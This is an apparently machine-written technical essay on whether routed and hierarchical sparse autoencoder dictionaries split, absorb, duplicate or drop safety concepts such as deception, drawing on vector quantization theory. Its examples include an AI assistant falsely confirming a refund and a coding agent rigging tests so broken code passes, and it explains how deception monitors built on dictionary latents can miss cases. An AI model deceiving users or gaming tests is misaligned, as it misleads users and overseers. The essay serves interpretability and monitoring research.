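# Do partitioned and hierarchical feature dictionaries split or duplicate safety-relevant concepts?

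## Feature dictionaries, codebooks and the ways a concept can go missing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to describe the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few of them. Ideally each direction stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a closing bracket. Some dictionaries have tens of millions of entries, so they take a lot of compute to train and are hard to survey. Researchers have therefore started to divide them, either into parts, with only one or a few used for a given input, or into levels that run from general to specific.

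Dividing a feature dictionary into parts can split up concepts that matter for AI safety, such as deception, refusal and harmful intent. A dictionary may still reconstruct the model's internal states very accurately on average, even if it stores "intent to deceive" in five places, stores it only for English text, or omits it.

### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes vectors of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as a running sum of the outputs of all the model's components so far. MLP activations are the vectors of hidden values inside the feed-forward blocks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), and each coordinate is a neuron. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used for tests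 in several SAE papers, the residual stream has 768 coordinates.

Reading a concept off a single neuron rarely works, because the same neuron might fire on unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires on the name of a city, a date and a piece of program code. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This can work if each feature is rarely present, though there is some interference when two occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks, for instance with five features represented in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons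 than features. A concept is then a direction in the whole activation space, and any one neuron responds a little to many concepts.

Neurons have done better than this in work from 2026. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, which is roughly as compact an account as SAEs give. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder units at their strongest activations, but they still mixed concepts over their wider range. Neurons also failed on very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the best-matching unit fired on the phrase in the text that activated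 it most. The transcoder's unit did so for 75.6 per cent of the phrases, and neurons for close to none. The argument for a large learned dictionary is therefore strongest for narrow concepts.

### The TopK sparse autoencoder

Much of the later work builds on the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a dictionary of $n$ latents (a latent is one learned unit), with $n$ much larger than $d$. The SAE computes

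$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}},$$

and training minimises the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ from the input and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one score per latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the other $n-k$ to zero. The decoder then multiplies each surviving score by that latent's decoder direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, adds up the results and puts the offset back. If $S$ is the set of surviving latents and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, the reconstruction is

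$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i .$$

Earlier SAEs used a penalty on activation size to produce sparsity, but the penalty also shrank every activation towards zero. TopK lets the researcher directly set L0, the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

An SAE is trained without concept labels. Apart from a mechanism to prevent unused latents, training involves only the reconstruction error and the limit of $k$ active latents. A latent ends up matching a human concept if doing so is an effective way to reduce the error within that limit, and most of the failures described below are cases where a different use of the latents reduces it more.

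### Codebooks pick, dictionaries add

Engineers met a simpler version of this problem decades earlier, when they compressed speech and images. The oldest example of quantization, according to Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, is rounding a number to the nearest integer. Vector quantization does the same to whole vectors. A codebook holds $M$ codewords $y_1, \dots, y_M$, and the encoder replaces each input by the nearest one:

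$$Q(x) = y_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j \lVert x - y_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

Distortion is the average error. The rate is the number of bits needed to specify one of $M$ codewords, which is $\log_2 M$. A higher rate allows lower distortion.

To find a good codebook, Gray's *Vector Quantization* starts from two conditions that any optimal codebook must meet. Every input must go to its nearest codeword, and every codeword must be the centroid of the inputs assigned to it (for squared error, their mean). Enforcing the two conditions in turn never increases the distortion. Statisticians know this procedure as k-means.

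The connection with SAEs shows up once the problem is in matrix form. Let the columns of $Y$ be the training vectors and the columns of $\Phi$ the $K$ codewords, and let $X$ record which codeword each input gets. Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, writes the codebook problem as

$$\min_{\Phi, X} \lVert Y - \Phi X \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_n \in \{e_1, \dots, e_K\},$$

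where $x_n$ is a column of $X$ and $e_i$ is the vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. So a codebook is a dictionary with exactly one active entry, whose coefficient has to equal one. If the coefficient may vary, the result is gain-shape vector quantization, where the codeword supplies a direction and the coefficient a length. If several coefficients may be nonzero, it is dictionary learning.

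*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) presents an algorithm that directly generalises k-means in this way. The algorithm first holds the dictionary fixed and searches for a few good coefficients for each training vector. It then updates the dictionary one column at a time. For each column, it takes only the training vectors that use it, computes the error they would have without it, and uses singular value decomposition to replace the column and its coefficients with the best rank-one approximation to that error. If each vector uses only one column, with a coefficient fixed at one, the updated column is the mean of the vectors that use it, and K-SVD reduces to k-means.

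A TopK SAE has nearly the same objective as K-SVD, but it computes its coefficients with one matrix multiplication, while K-SVD runs a search for each input. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) takes an intermediate approach. It replaces activations inside language models with the sum of the $k$ most similar codewords, so several entries are active but each has coefficient one.

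Codebooks and feature dictionaries differ in one important way, which is how much a single entry has to encode. A codeword has to encode the entire input, including its language, topic, tone and whatever else is in the activation. No codeword can encode "deceit" alone, so a codebook necessarily splits every general concept across codewords. A dictionary latent only has to contribute one component to a sum, so a dictionary may or may not split a concept.

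A codebook with 24,576 entries has 24,576 possible outputs, while a dictionary of that size with $k = 32$ has about $10^{105}$ possible sets of active latents, even before counting the coefficients. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that a TopK SAE divides the input space into regions, one for each set of active latents, and acts as an affine map inside each region. This makes the SAE a generalised k-means, but its regions share decoder directions. The paper also shows that if accuracy were all that mattered, one would fit separate directions in every region. This reduces the error, but the third coordinate in one region then has no relation in meaning to the third coordinate in another.

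A k-means codebook sorts inputs by distance, whereas a dictionary with one active entry sorts them by direction. *Machine learning in acoustics* (2019) illustrates the dictionary's cells as wedges that fan out from the origin. A codebook may therefore assign a faint and a strong instance of the same concept to two codewords, where a dictionary can use one latent at two activation values. So results about codebooks carry over best to the step that sorts inputs into groups, and much less well to the sums inside a group.

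### Flat, routed and hierarchical dictionaries

In a flat dictionary of twelve latents with $k = 3$, any three latents may be active on any input.

A routed dictionary would split the row into three sub-dictionaries of four latents each, which papers often call experts. A router, a small classifier that runs first, selects one sub-dictionary, and all three active latents come from it. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Switch SAE, which has this layout. In Budd and colleagues' geometry, a routed dictionary shares decoder directions within each sub-dictionary but not between them.

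Hierarchical dictionaries are either nested or gated. Instead of separate partitions, a nested dictionary of twelve latents might have overlapping groups made up of the first three latents, the first six and all twelve. Training requires each group to reconstruct the input without using the latents outside it, which pushes the first three towards general concepts. The Matryoshka SAE in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) is nested. A gated dictionary arranges its latents in a tree, for example with latent 1 as the parent of latents 4, 5 and 6, and the children can be active only when their parent is.

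### One concept, four failures

Suppose a model has a single internal direction for the intent to deceive. Whether real models have one is an empirical question. The direction is present when a chat assistant falsely tells a customer that a refund has gone through, when it tells the same lie in German or Japanese, and when a coding agent hard-codes the expected output so that a broken function passes its tests. A faithful dictionary would have one latent with this decoder direction, active in all of these cases, and separate latents for code, German and refunds.

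Splitting means that only narrower latents represent the concept. The dictionary has a latent for deceit in English chat, another for deceit in Python and another for deceit in German, and none for deceit. Each may be perfectly interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues describe the same thing for punctuation, where latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a latent for punctuation marks. The general direction survives as an ingredient of every narrow decoder direction, but no single activation value reports it. They have a separate term, composition, for latents that fuse independent properties, such as "red triangle". Deceit in Python is arguably both at once, since Python does not imply deceit in the way that a comma implies punctuation. (Gray also uses the word "splitting", for a deliberate trick in which the designer grows a codebook by replacing one codeword with two slightly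 different ones. That is a design step, and nothing has gone wrong.)

In absorption, the general latent exists but doesn't fire on some cases of its concept, because a more specific latent covers them. For example, the deceit latent might fire on deceit in chat in every language but not in code, where a latent for "test-rigging in Python" fires instead. Training favours this because the number of active latents is limited. If $v$ is the deceit direction and $c$ is the code direction, an activation $v + c$ needs two active latents when the dictionary stores $v$ and $c$ separately, but only one when it has a latent with direction $v + c$. The freed slot can represent another part of the input, which reduces the error. In Bussmann and colleagues' example, a latent for female names fires on "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent.

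Duplication means that two or more latents carry the same concept with nearly the same decoder direction. Here the dictionary might have a full deceit latent in the sub-dictionary that handles chat and another in the one that handles code. The usual test compares decoder directions; Mudide and colleagues count a latent as a likely duplicate if its nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.9. How well does such a test tell duplication from splitting? Take two split latents with directions $v + a c_1$ and $v + a c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ stand for two settings, all three vectors have length one and are perpendicular, and $a$ says how much of the setting is mixed in. Their cosine similarity is

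$$\frac{1}{1 + a^2}.$$

With equal parts of deceit and setting ($a = 1$), this value is 0.5, and the test does not flag the pair. It exceeds 0.9 only when $a$ is below one third. So in this simple model there is no sharp boundary between splitting and duplication, and a count of near-identical directions misses most splitting. Duplication is an old problem, and Aharon and colleagues advised removing one of any two dictionary entries that were too close and replacing it with the worst-represented training vector.

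A dropped concept is one that the model's activations contain but the dictionary has no usable latent for. For example, a classifier trained on labelled examples could find a deceit direction in the activations, but in the SAE that direction is lost in the reconstruction error or spread thinly over latents for other things. Rare concepts are most at risk, since leaving them out adds little to the average error. A related problem is the dead latent, which never activates. In a TopK SAE, as *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a latent can have a positive score and still die because it never makes the top $k$ on any input. Gao and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents with only 12 million alive. In their own tests, up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures, and 7 per cent of the latents in their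 largest dictionary died even with countermeasures. Dead latents don't prove that any particular concept is missing, but they leave fewer latents available for rare concepts.

### What the failures cost in use

The simplest use of a dictionary is to find the latent for a concept and raise an alarm when it fires. In an invented set of 1,000 deceptive passages, 600 are English chat, 250 are chat in other languages and 150 are code. A faithful latent catches all 1,000. If the dictionary has split the concept by setting, the best single latent catches 600. If a code latent has absorbed the coding cases, the general latent catches 850. This is probably worse, because someone who reads its strongest examples sees only deceptive chat, labels it "deceit" and has no sign that the coding cases are missing. Duplication in a routed dictionary can do as much damage as splitting, since each copy is active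 only on inputs that the router sends to its sub-dictionary. But duplication is easier to fix, by searching for near-identical directions and monitoring all of them.

Gao and colleagues measured something close to this. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they fitted a one-variable classifier to each latent in turn and recorded the best result. A split concept should score badly because each classifier uses only one latent. However, a good score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a unit can separate the test set without representing the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988 on the two-word phrases (the AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one), but hardly any of those neurons had the phrase in the example that activated them most strongly.

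Steering, or changing a model's behaviour through a concept, has stricter requirements. Tamkin and colleagues find the codewords that are active when a behaviour is present, then switch them on while the model generates text. They tested this on a small network that had learned an artificial system of 100 states, where individual codewords identified states with 97.1 per cent precision, against 70.5 per cent for the best neurons. Replacing the codewords for one state with those for another moved the network's predictions almost entirely to the new state. This worked so well because the codewords corresponded closely to the states. If a deceit concept is split between English and Python latents, suppressing the English latent does not affect the Python one, and amplifying the Python latent adds Python along with the deceit. If the concept is duplicated, suppressing one copy does nothing whenever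 the router selects a different sub-dictionary. Mudide and colleagues raise the possibility that duplication complicates steering, but did not test it.

Auditing is the most vulnerable of the three uses, because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. If a concept is split, the auditor finds "rigged unit tests" and "false refund confirmations" as separate entries and may never learn that the model represents them as one concept. If the concept has dropped out, it won't appear in the dictionary at all. Mudide and colleagues mention an estimate that even 34 million latents left orders of magnitude more features undiscovered, so an audit of this kind can find deception but can't rule it out. Dictionary size is also a poor guide to coverage. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represented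 new concepts, while the others represented much the same information more sparsely.

All of this can also happen in a flat dictionary, which has no router or hierarchy. Bussmann and colleagues trained a series of flat dictionaries, from 30 to 10,000 latents, on a small model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, a single latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names including "Lily". In the one with 1,000, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", because a specialised latent fired on the name instead. If "intent to deceive" is split across several latents in a routed dictionary, it might have been split in a flat one too. Finding out whether routing caused the split requires a comparison with a flat dictionary of the same size and L0.

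In a partitioned dictionary, a latent in one sub-dictionary can't respond to an input that the router sends to another, so a concept that occurs on both sides of a boundary has to be copied, split or lost, however good the training is. A nested hierarchy may instead protect general latents from absorption, but in a gated hierarchy, if a parent fails to fire, none of its children can fire. It is an open question how much these effects add to the splitting that sparsity already causes.

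## What quantization theory says a partition or hierarchy costs

Speech and image engineers divided their codebooks in the 1980s because undivided ones took too much work to search, and interpretability researchers now divide dictionaries for the same reason. Gersho and Gray (1992), in *Constrained Vector Quantization*, regard a codebook fitted to the input distribution as the best possible way to quantize a single vector, but say that its complexity severely limits its practical use. At 20 bits per vector, the encoder has to store about a million codewords and compare every input with all of them, and each further bit doubles the work.

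The remedy is to allow only codebooks whose structure makes the search quick. At a fixed rate, this restriction either leaves the smallest achievable error unchanged or raises it, because the structured codebooks are a subset of all codebooks. The size of any increase depends on the structure.

### Trees, classes, stages and products

In a tree-structured codebook, the encoder compares the input with two test vectors at each node and takes the branch with the closer one, until it reaches a codeword. Twenty of these two-way choices replace a million comparisons, but storage roughly doubles because the test vectors must be stored too. *Speech coding based upon vector quantization* (Buzo, Gray and colleagues, 1980) found that coding whole vectors of speech parameters saved 15 to 20 bits per frame over coding the parameters one at a time. According to Gray and Neuhoff, combining this with a tree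 search led to an intelligible speech coder at 800 bits per second, comparable with parameter-by-parameter coders at four times the rate.

Gray and Neuhoff report that the tree produces 17 per cent more squared error than the best codebook of the same rate in low dimensions (a loss of 0.7 decibels) and 66 per cent more in very high dimensions (2.2 decibels). The main cause is the shape of the cells, the regions of inputs that share a codeword. Ideal cells are nearly round, but repeated halving produces cubes and half-cubes, whose corners are far from the codeword in the middle.

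Among dictionaries, the closest match is the gated kind, where a child latent may fire only if its parent does. It has the same weakness as the tree, in that the encoder can't take back an early choice. The nearest codeword for an input just to one side of the first cut may lie in a branch that the search never visits. (Searching several branches at once helps, at extra cost.)

Classified vector quantization is an even closer precedent for routed dictionaries. Ramamurthi and Gersho (1986), in *Classified Vector Quantization of Images*, aimed to keep vector quantization from degrading edges. They ran a classifier over each block of pixels, then coded it with a codebook designed for its class. The pictures looked better than with ordinary vector quantization, and the complexity was much lower.

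Pictures can improve even though structure never lowers the achievable error, partly because Ramamurthi and Gersho were reporting perceptual quality rather than squared error. A blurred edge bothers viewers more than its share of the error would suggest, so a codebook trained on average error probably has too few codewords for edges, and a separate codebook reserves some for them. Deceptive passages may likewise matter more than their share of the error in SAE training data, and a separate sub-dictionary would reserve features for them in the same way. But designers chose the image classes to follow perceptual features, whereas a Switch SAE's router learns its classes mainly by reducing reconstruction error, which doesn't particularly favor forming a class for deception.

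Multistage quantization, which Juang and A. H. Gray introduced in 1982, goes from coarse to fine without branching. One codebook supplies a rough approximation, a second codes the remaining error, and the decoder adds the two codewords. Two codebooks of 1,024 codewords each therefore provide 1,048,576 possible sums from only 2,048 stored vectors. This method loses accuracy relative to an unconstrained codebook of the same size because the sums can't be placed as freely, and because coding the residual stage by stage doesn't always find the best sum. Nested dictionaries loosely resemble this design. The later latents of a Matryoshka SAE add detail to what the first few reconstruct, but its encoder computes all the latents at once instead of in stages.

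A tree has a separate second-level codebook under every first-level branch, so any detail that recurs under several branches takes up a codeword in each. A multistage quantizer uses one second-stage codebook for all first-stage outcomes, so it can store that detail once. Gray and Neuhoff also describe an intermediate design by Chan and Gersho, called codebook sharing, in which groups of first-stage outcomes use the same second-stage codebook and the designer decides how many codebooks to keep.

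Sharing a second stage across first-stage cells need not reduce accuracy much. Lee and Neuhoff observed that at high rates these cells differ almost only in size and orientation. If the encoder rescales and rotates each residual to compensate, a single second stage performs nearly as well as an optimal codebook. The equivalent for a dictionary would be to leave general latents, such as one for deceit, available to every input and route only the specific ones.

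A product code splits the description of each input into parts rather than sorting the inputs into groups. Gain-shape quantization, for example, has one codebook for length and another for direction, and every input uses both. Storage and search again grow with the sum of the codebook sizes instead of their product. But the codewords available for one part can't depend on which codeword is chosen for another. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) applies the subset argument to image tokenizers, which turn pictures into sequences of discrete symbols. At equal rate, the lowest achievable error is no higher for a free codebook than for a product code, and no higher for a product code than for coding each coordinate separately.

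The corresponding dictionary would apply separate sub-dictionaries for language, topic and intent to every input, and could store deceit once. A routed dictionary uses only one part for each input, and that part has to contain everything worth recording about the input.

### What a router can save

Some of this can be made exact. Let $X$ be the input and $\hat X$ its reconstruction, and let $I(X;\hat X)$ be their mutual information, the number of bits that the reconstruction conveys about the input. The rate-distortion function,

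$$R_X(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}\lVert X-\hat X\rVert^2 \le D} I(X;\hat X),$$

is the lowest rate at which any code can keep the average error at or below $D$, provided that it may code long runs of inputs together. In the early 1970s Robert Gray extended this to the case where encoder and decoder both know some second variable $Y$, as Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, recount. The conditional function $R_{X|Y}(D)$ has the same form, with $I(X;\hat X \mid Y)$ in place of $I(X;\hat X)$. The two functions satisfy

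$$R_{X|Y}(D) \;\le\; R_X(D) \;\le\; R_{X|Y}(D) + I(X;Y).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a code is free to ignore $Y$. For the right-hand one, take the reconstruction that is best when $Y$ is known. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(X;\hat X) \;\le\; I(X;\hat X, Y) \;=\; I(X;Y) + I(X;\hat X\mid Y),$$

so a code that doesn't know $Y$ needs at most $I(X;Y)$ extra bits.

Now let $Y$ be a router's choice among $m$ sub-dictionaries. The choice is a function of the input, so $I(X;Y)$ equals the entropy $H(Y)$, the average number of bits in the choice, which is at most $\log_2 m$. A router with 16 sub-dictionaries can therefore save at most 4 bits on the rest of the description. Decoding the latents also requires identifying their sub-dictionary, which takes $H(Y)$ bits, so there is no net saving.

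The total for a routed code, $H(Y) + R_{X|Y}(D)$, is thus never below the flat rate $R_X(D)$. The same algebra limits how far above it can be. Let $\hat X^*$ be the best flat reconstruction. Since $Y$ is a function of $X$, we have $I(X;\hat X^*\mid Y) = R_X(D) - I(Y;\hat X^*)$, and so

$$0 \;\le\; H(Y) + R_{X|Y}(D) - R_X(D) \;\le\; H(Y\mid \hat X^*).$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the router's choice given the best flat reconstruction. If the router separates Python from German, any decent reconstruction of the activation shows which of the two it came from, so the uncertainty is close to zero and the partition wastes almost no bits. If the router instead divides a continuous range, such as polite to curt, reconstructions near the boundary don't clearly show which side the activation came from, and some of the bits that specify the side are wasted. For a 16-way router,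 this waste is at most 4 bits.

The bound assumes that every part gets the best possible code for its own inputs, however large that code has to be. Under that assumption, partitioning seems to add little overhead. But a routed dictionary of fixed total width gives each of its 16 parts only a sixteenth of the latents, and this restriction matters far more than the router's 4 bits.

### Equal width, unequal choice

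Take again the flat dictionary of 24,576 latents with 32 active on each input. Naming one of its $10^{105}$ or so possible active sets takes

$$\log_2 \binom{24576}{32} \approx 349 \text{ bits}.$$

Divide the same latents into 16 equal sub-dictionaries of 1,536 and open one per input. Naming the active set now takes

$$\log_2 16 + \log_2 \binom{1536}{32} \approx 4 + 221 = 225 \text{ bits}.$$

The routed dictionary loses about 128 bits of choice within the open part and regains 4 from the router, so it ends up about 124 bits short. Both dictionaries have 32 activation values to set as well, which the count leaves out. The shortfall grows steadily with the number of parts:

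| Sub-dictionaries | Latents in each | Bits to name 32 active latents | Bits from the router | Total bits | Shortfall against flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,576 | 349.0 | 0 | 349.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12,288 | 317.0 | 1 | 318.0 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 284.9 | 2 | 286.9 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 1,536 | 220.6 | 4 | 224.6 | 124.4 |
| 64 | 384 | 155.1 | 6 | 161.1 | 187.9 |

There is a simple rule behind these numbers. With $k$ active latents and $m$ sub-dictionaries, each active latent has $m$ times fewer candidates, which costs $\log_2 m$ bits per latent, and the router restores $\log_2 m$ once. The shortfall is therefore roughly

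$$(k-1)\log_2 m .$$

For a codebook, $k = 1$ and the shortfall is zero, because sorting a million codewords into 16 groups doesn't change how many there are. In a dictionary, a 16-way partition loses about 4 bits for every active latent after the first, because it removes combinations of latents from different groups. This limits how far the experience of the 1980s carries over. Classified quantization of images could partition a codebook with almost no loss, but a routed SAE of the same total width can't do the same with its dictionary.

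At equal stored width, the routed dictionary is less expressive than the flat one, with 124 fewer bits of choice. But it also needs less computation. The flat encoder computes 24,576 scores for every input, while the routed one computes 1,536 plus 16 for the router, nearly sixteen times fewer. If each of the 16 sub-dictionaries instead had the full 24,576 latents, the computation per input would be almost the same as for the flat dictionary, and the routed dictionary would have about 353 bits of choice against the flat dictionary's 349. To match the flat dictionary, each sub-dictionary would need about 22,500 latents, or some 360,000 in all.

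This complicates comparisons between routed and flat dictionaries. Fang and colleagues say a fair comparison of quantizers requires inputs with the same distribution and codes with the same rate. The input distribution matters because doubling the scale of the vectors quadruples the lowest achievable squared error, so errors measured on different layers or models can't be compared directly.

The condition on rate is harder to meet here, because a flat control with the same width and L0 has 124 more bits of choice. If the routed dictionary does worse, the cause might be where the router's boundaries fall or just having fewer possible combinations of active latents. A second routed dictionary with more active latents would help distinguish these explanations. With 1,536 latents per part, about 57 active latents would match the flat control's 349 bits.

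The 124 bits may not matter much in practice, because the count is an upper bound and real inputs use a tiny fraction of the possible sets. If the latents fell into 16 groups that never occurred together, the routed dictionary would lose only combinations that no input needed. The loss matters when an input needs latents from different groups, such as a general deceit latent with latents for Python.

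### Coding in levels

A nested dictionary should reconstruct the input from its first few latents as well as any dictionary of that size could, and from all its latents as well as a flat dictionary of full size. Equitz and Cover worked out when a code can do both. The sender first transmits a coarse description with error $D_1$, then adds a supplement that reduces the error to $D_2$. The source is successively refinable if the coarse description needs only $R(D_1)$ bits and the two together need only $R(D_2)$, so that stopping early and continuing are both optimal.

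Their theorem is that this is possible exactly when some pair of optimal reconstructions, $\hat X_1$ coarse and $\hat X_2$ fine, forms a Markov chain with the input:

$$X \to \hat X_2 \to \hat X_1 .$$

In words, once we know the fine reconstruction, the coarse one depends on nothing else about the input. We must be able to produce the best coarse description by blurring the best fine one.

A Gaussian source with squared error meets the condition. For variance $\sigma^2$ the rate is $\tfrac12 \log_2(\sigma^2/D)$ bits per sample, and the two stages add up exactly:

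$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D_1} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{D_1}{D_2} = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D_2}.$$

A multistage code achieves this in the limit of long blocks. It has one codebook of coarse vectors and one of corrections, and any coarse vector can combine with any correction. So in the Gaussian case a two-level code can share all its fine detail across branches, without duplicating it, and still lose nothing. It is also far quicker to search, because the encoder searches two small codebooks in turn rather than all their combinations.

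The result holds only for long blocks of Gaussian numbers coded jointly. For a single normally distributed number coded by itself, the best 2-bit quantizer has cell boundaries at 0 and ±0.98. The best 3-bit quantizer, which Equitz and Cover show in a diagram, has them at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. The 3-bit cell from 0.50 to 1.05 crosses the 2-bit boundary at 0.98, so the fine cells don't fit inside the coarse ones. To use three bits optimally, the encoder must be designed for three bits from the start.

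Some sources fail however long the blocks are. Equitz and Cover give an example with three values, 1, 2 and 3, where 2 is rare (a probability below about 0.17), the other two are equally likely, and the error is the absolute difference. For certain pairs of error levels, the best coarse description uses all three values, with 2 as a compromise when there are too few bits to decide between 1 and 3. The best finer description uses only 1 and 3. A two-valued variable can't provide all the information needed for the three-valued description, so the Markov condition fails. The example is very small, but it has a counterpart in hierarchical dictionaries, where an entry that is useful at the general level may be absent from the best description at the specific level. If so, a dictionary that must keep the general entry has a higher reconstruction error.

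Lastras and Berger proved in 2001 that, for squared error, the rate loss at each of two levels need never exceed half a bit per sample, whatever the source. That is small for an image compressed at several bits per pixel, but less reassuring for activations. If each of the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream counts as a sample, the limit is 384 bits, which is more than the flat dictionary in the example above needs to specify which features are active. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a large loss for hierarchical SAEs, although this is a worst case and the actual loss may be close to zero.

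Two other results are more favorable to hierarchies. Merhav (2008), in *On the Statistical Physics of Directed Polymers in a Random Medium*, shows that randomly chosen tree codes reach the rate-distortion limit under a symmetry condition, provided the encoder searches the entire tree for the best path. The analogy to feature hierarchies is rough, because the tree in that proof branches once for each successive symbol of a sequence, while a feature hierarchy branches from general to specific within one vector. Still, the result suggests that much of the harm comes from fixing the choice at one level before considering the next, and less from the tree itself.

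Gray adds that a tree with variable depth may even outperform a fully searched flat codebook. The designer grows a large tree and prunes the branches that contribute least, so that easy inputs get shorter codes than difficult ones. This is consistent with the subset argument, which compares codes that use the same number of bits for every input. The equivalent for a dictionary would be to let the number of active latents vary between inputs.

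### From reconstruction error to concepts

All these results are about reconstruction error, and two dictionaries with the same error can represent a concept quite differently. In absorption, for example, a dictionary with a fused latent for deceit in code can match the error of one with separate latents for deceit and for code, even though no general deceit latent in the first dictionary fires on deceitful code.

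Boundaries cause a similar mismatch. Gray notes that vector quantization suffers little if the encoder picks a codeword close to the nearest one instead of the nearest itself, so quick, imperfect searches are safe for compression. They are less safe for monitoring a model for deception. If an input drifts across a boundary and a different sub-dictionary reconstructs it almost equally well, the error barely changes, but every latent being monitored may stop activating.

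Another option is to change the definition of error. Gray and Neuhoff discuss squared errors weighted according to the input, which engineers used to make compression match human hearing. Weighting the deceit direction heavily in the same way would strongly favor dictionaries that represent it well, but one must already know the direction to do this, so there is less need for the dictionary. They also mention a criterion of Kolmogorov's that limits the largest error on any input and not just the average. Under this criterion a rare concept would count as much as a common one, which it doesn't under the average error that SAE training uses.

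The theorems also describe the best possible code of each kind, which training may not find. In image tokenizers, free codebooks have the lowest achievable error, but for several years they did worse than product and scalar codes because training left many codewords unused. Fang and colleagues find that free codebooks do best with recent training methods, as the theory predicts. Flat dictionaries have a similar problem with dead latents, so a routed dictionary might do better than a flat one in an experiment despite having fewer combinations. Fang and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a codebook with the lowest possible error uses all its codewords, but that a codebook can use all of them and still have a high error. Similarly, a router that uses every sub-dictionary equally often hasn't necessarily found a good partition.

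Description length offers a partial bridge between compression and concepts. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), treat an SAE as a code for communicating activations and look for the dictionary that does so accurately in the shortest message. They argue that this avoids some of the undesirable splitting that sparsity rewards, and that it points towards hierarchical designs. The idea has a close relative in older work. When a code may use messages of varying length, as Gray and Neuhoff explain, the optimal encoder minimises squared error plus a multiple of the message length:

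$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{bits used for } x).$$

An SAE trained with a penalty on the number of active latents has nearly the same objective, except that the penalty is the same for every latent, however common or rare.

The change of price can reverse a preference for fused latents, though only just. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are deceptive and 20 per cent are code, independently of each other. A dictionary with one latent for each has 0.210 active latents per input on average. A fused dictionary with three latents, for honest code, deceit outside code and deceit in code, has 0.208, so sparsity favours the fused version. Now charge for information. Reporting whether a latent with frequency $p$ is on or off costs

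$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. If the code reports each latent separately, the dictionary with one latent per concept costs 0.803 bits per input and the fused one 0.806, and the dictionary with a proper deceit latent wins.

The unfused dictionary's code is only 0.003 bits shorter, however, and that figure leaves out the activation value that each active latent also needs. Once recording a value takes more than about 1.6 bits, the fused dictionary has the shorter code again. But the fused dictionary has to store an extra decoder direction, and it is less accurate when the strengths of the two concepts vary separately, because it uses one activation value for both. A dictionary chosen by description length can therefore still split deceit by setting, depending on how finely the code records activation values and how much accuracy is lost by fusing the latents.

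## Boundaries between partitions: which concepts are copied and which are dropped

For a number spread uniformly between 0 and 1, three free cells give a squared error of 1/108, while a tree that first cuts at 1/2 and then halves one side gives about 0.0130, which is 41 per cent worse. A cell of width $w$ adds $w^3/12$ to the error, so the totals are

$$3\cdot\frac{(1/3)^3}{12}=\frac{1}{108}\approx 0.0093 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(1/2)^3+(1/4)^3+(1/4)^3}{12}\approx 0.0130 .$$

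The free codewords are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. If the tree halves the upper side, its codewords are at 1/4, 5/8 and 7/8, with none for the middle. It codes 0.49 as 0.25 and 0.51 as 0.625, although the two inputs are almost the same. A concept that occupied the middle third of the range would have its own codeword in the free code, but in the tree half of it goes to each branch. (A tree that happened to cut at 1/3 first would match the free code, so the harm depends on where the first cut falls.)

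A concept such as deceit might appear in all 16 regions of a routed dictionary, whereas a boundary on a line separates only two. Each sub-dictionary either has a latent for the concept or doesn't.

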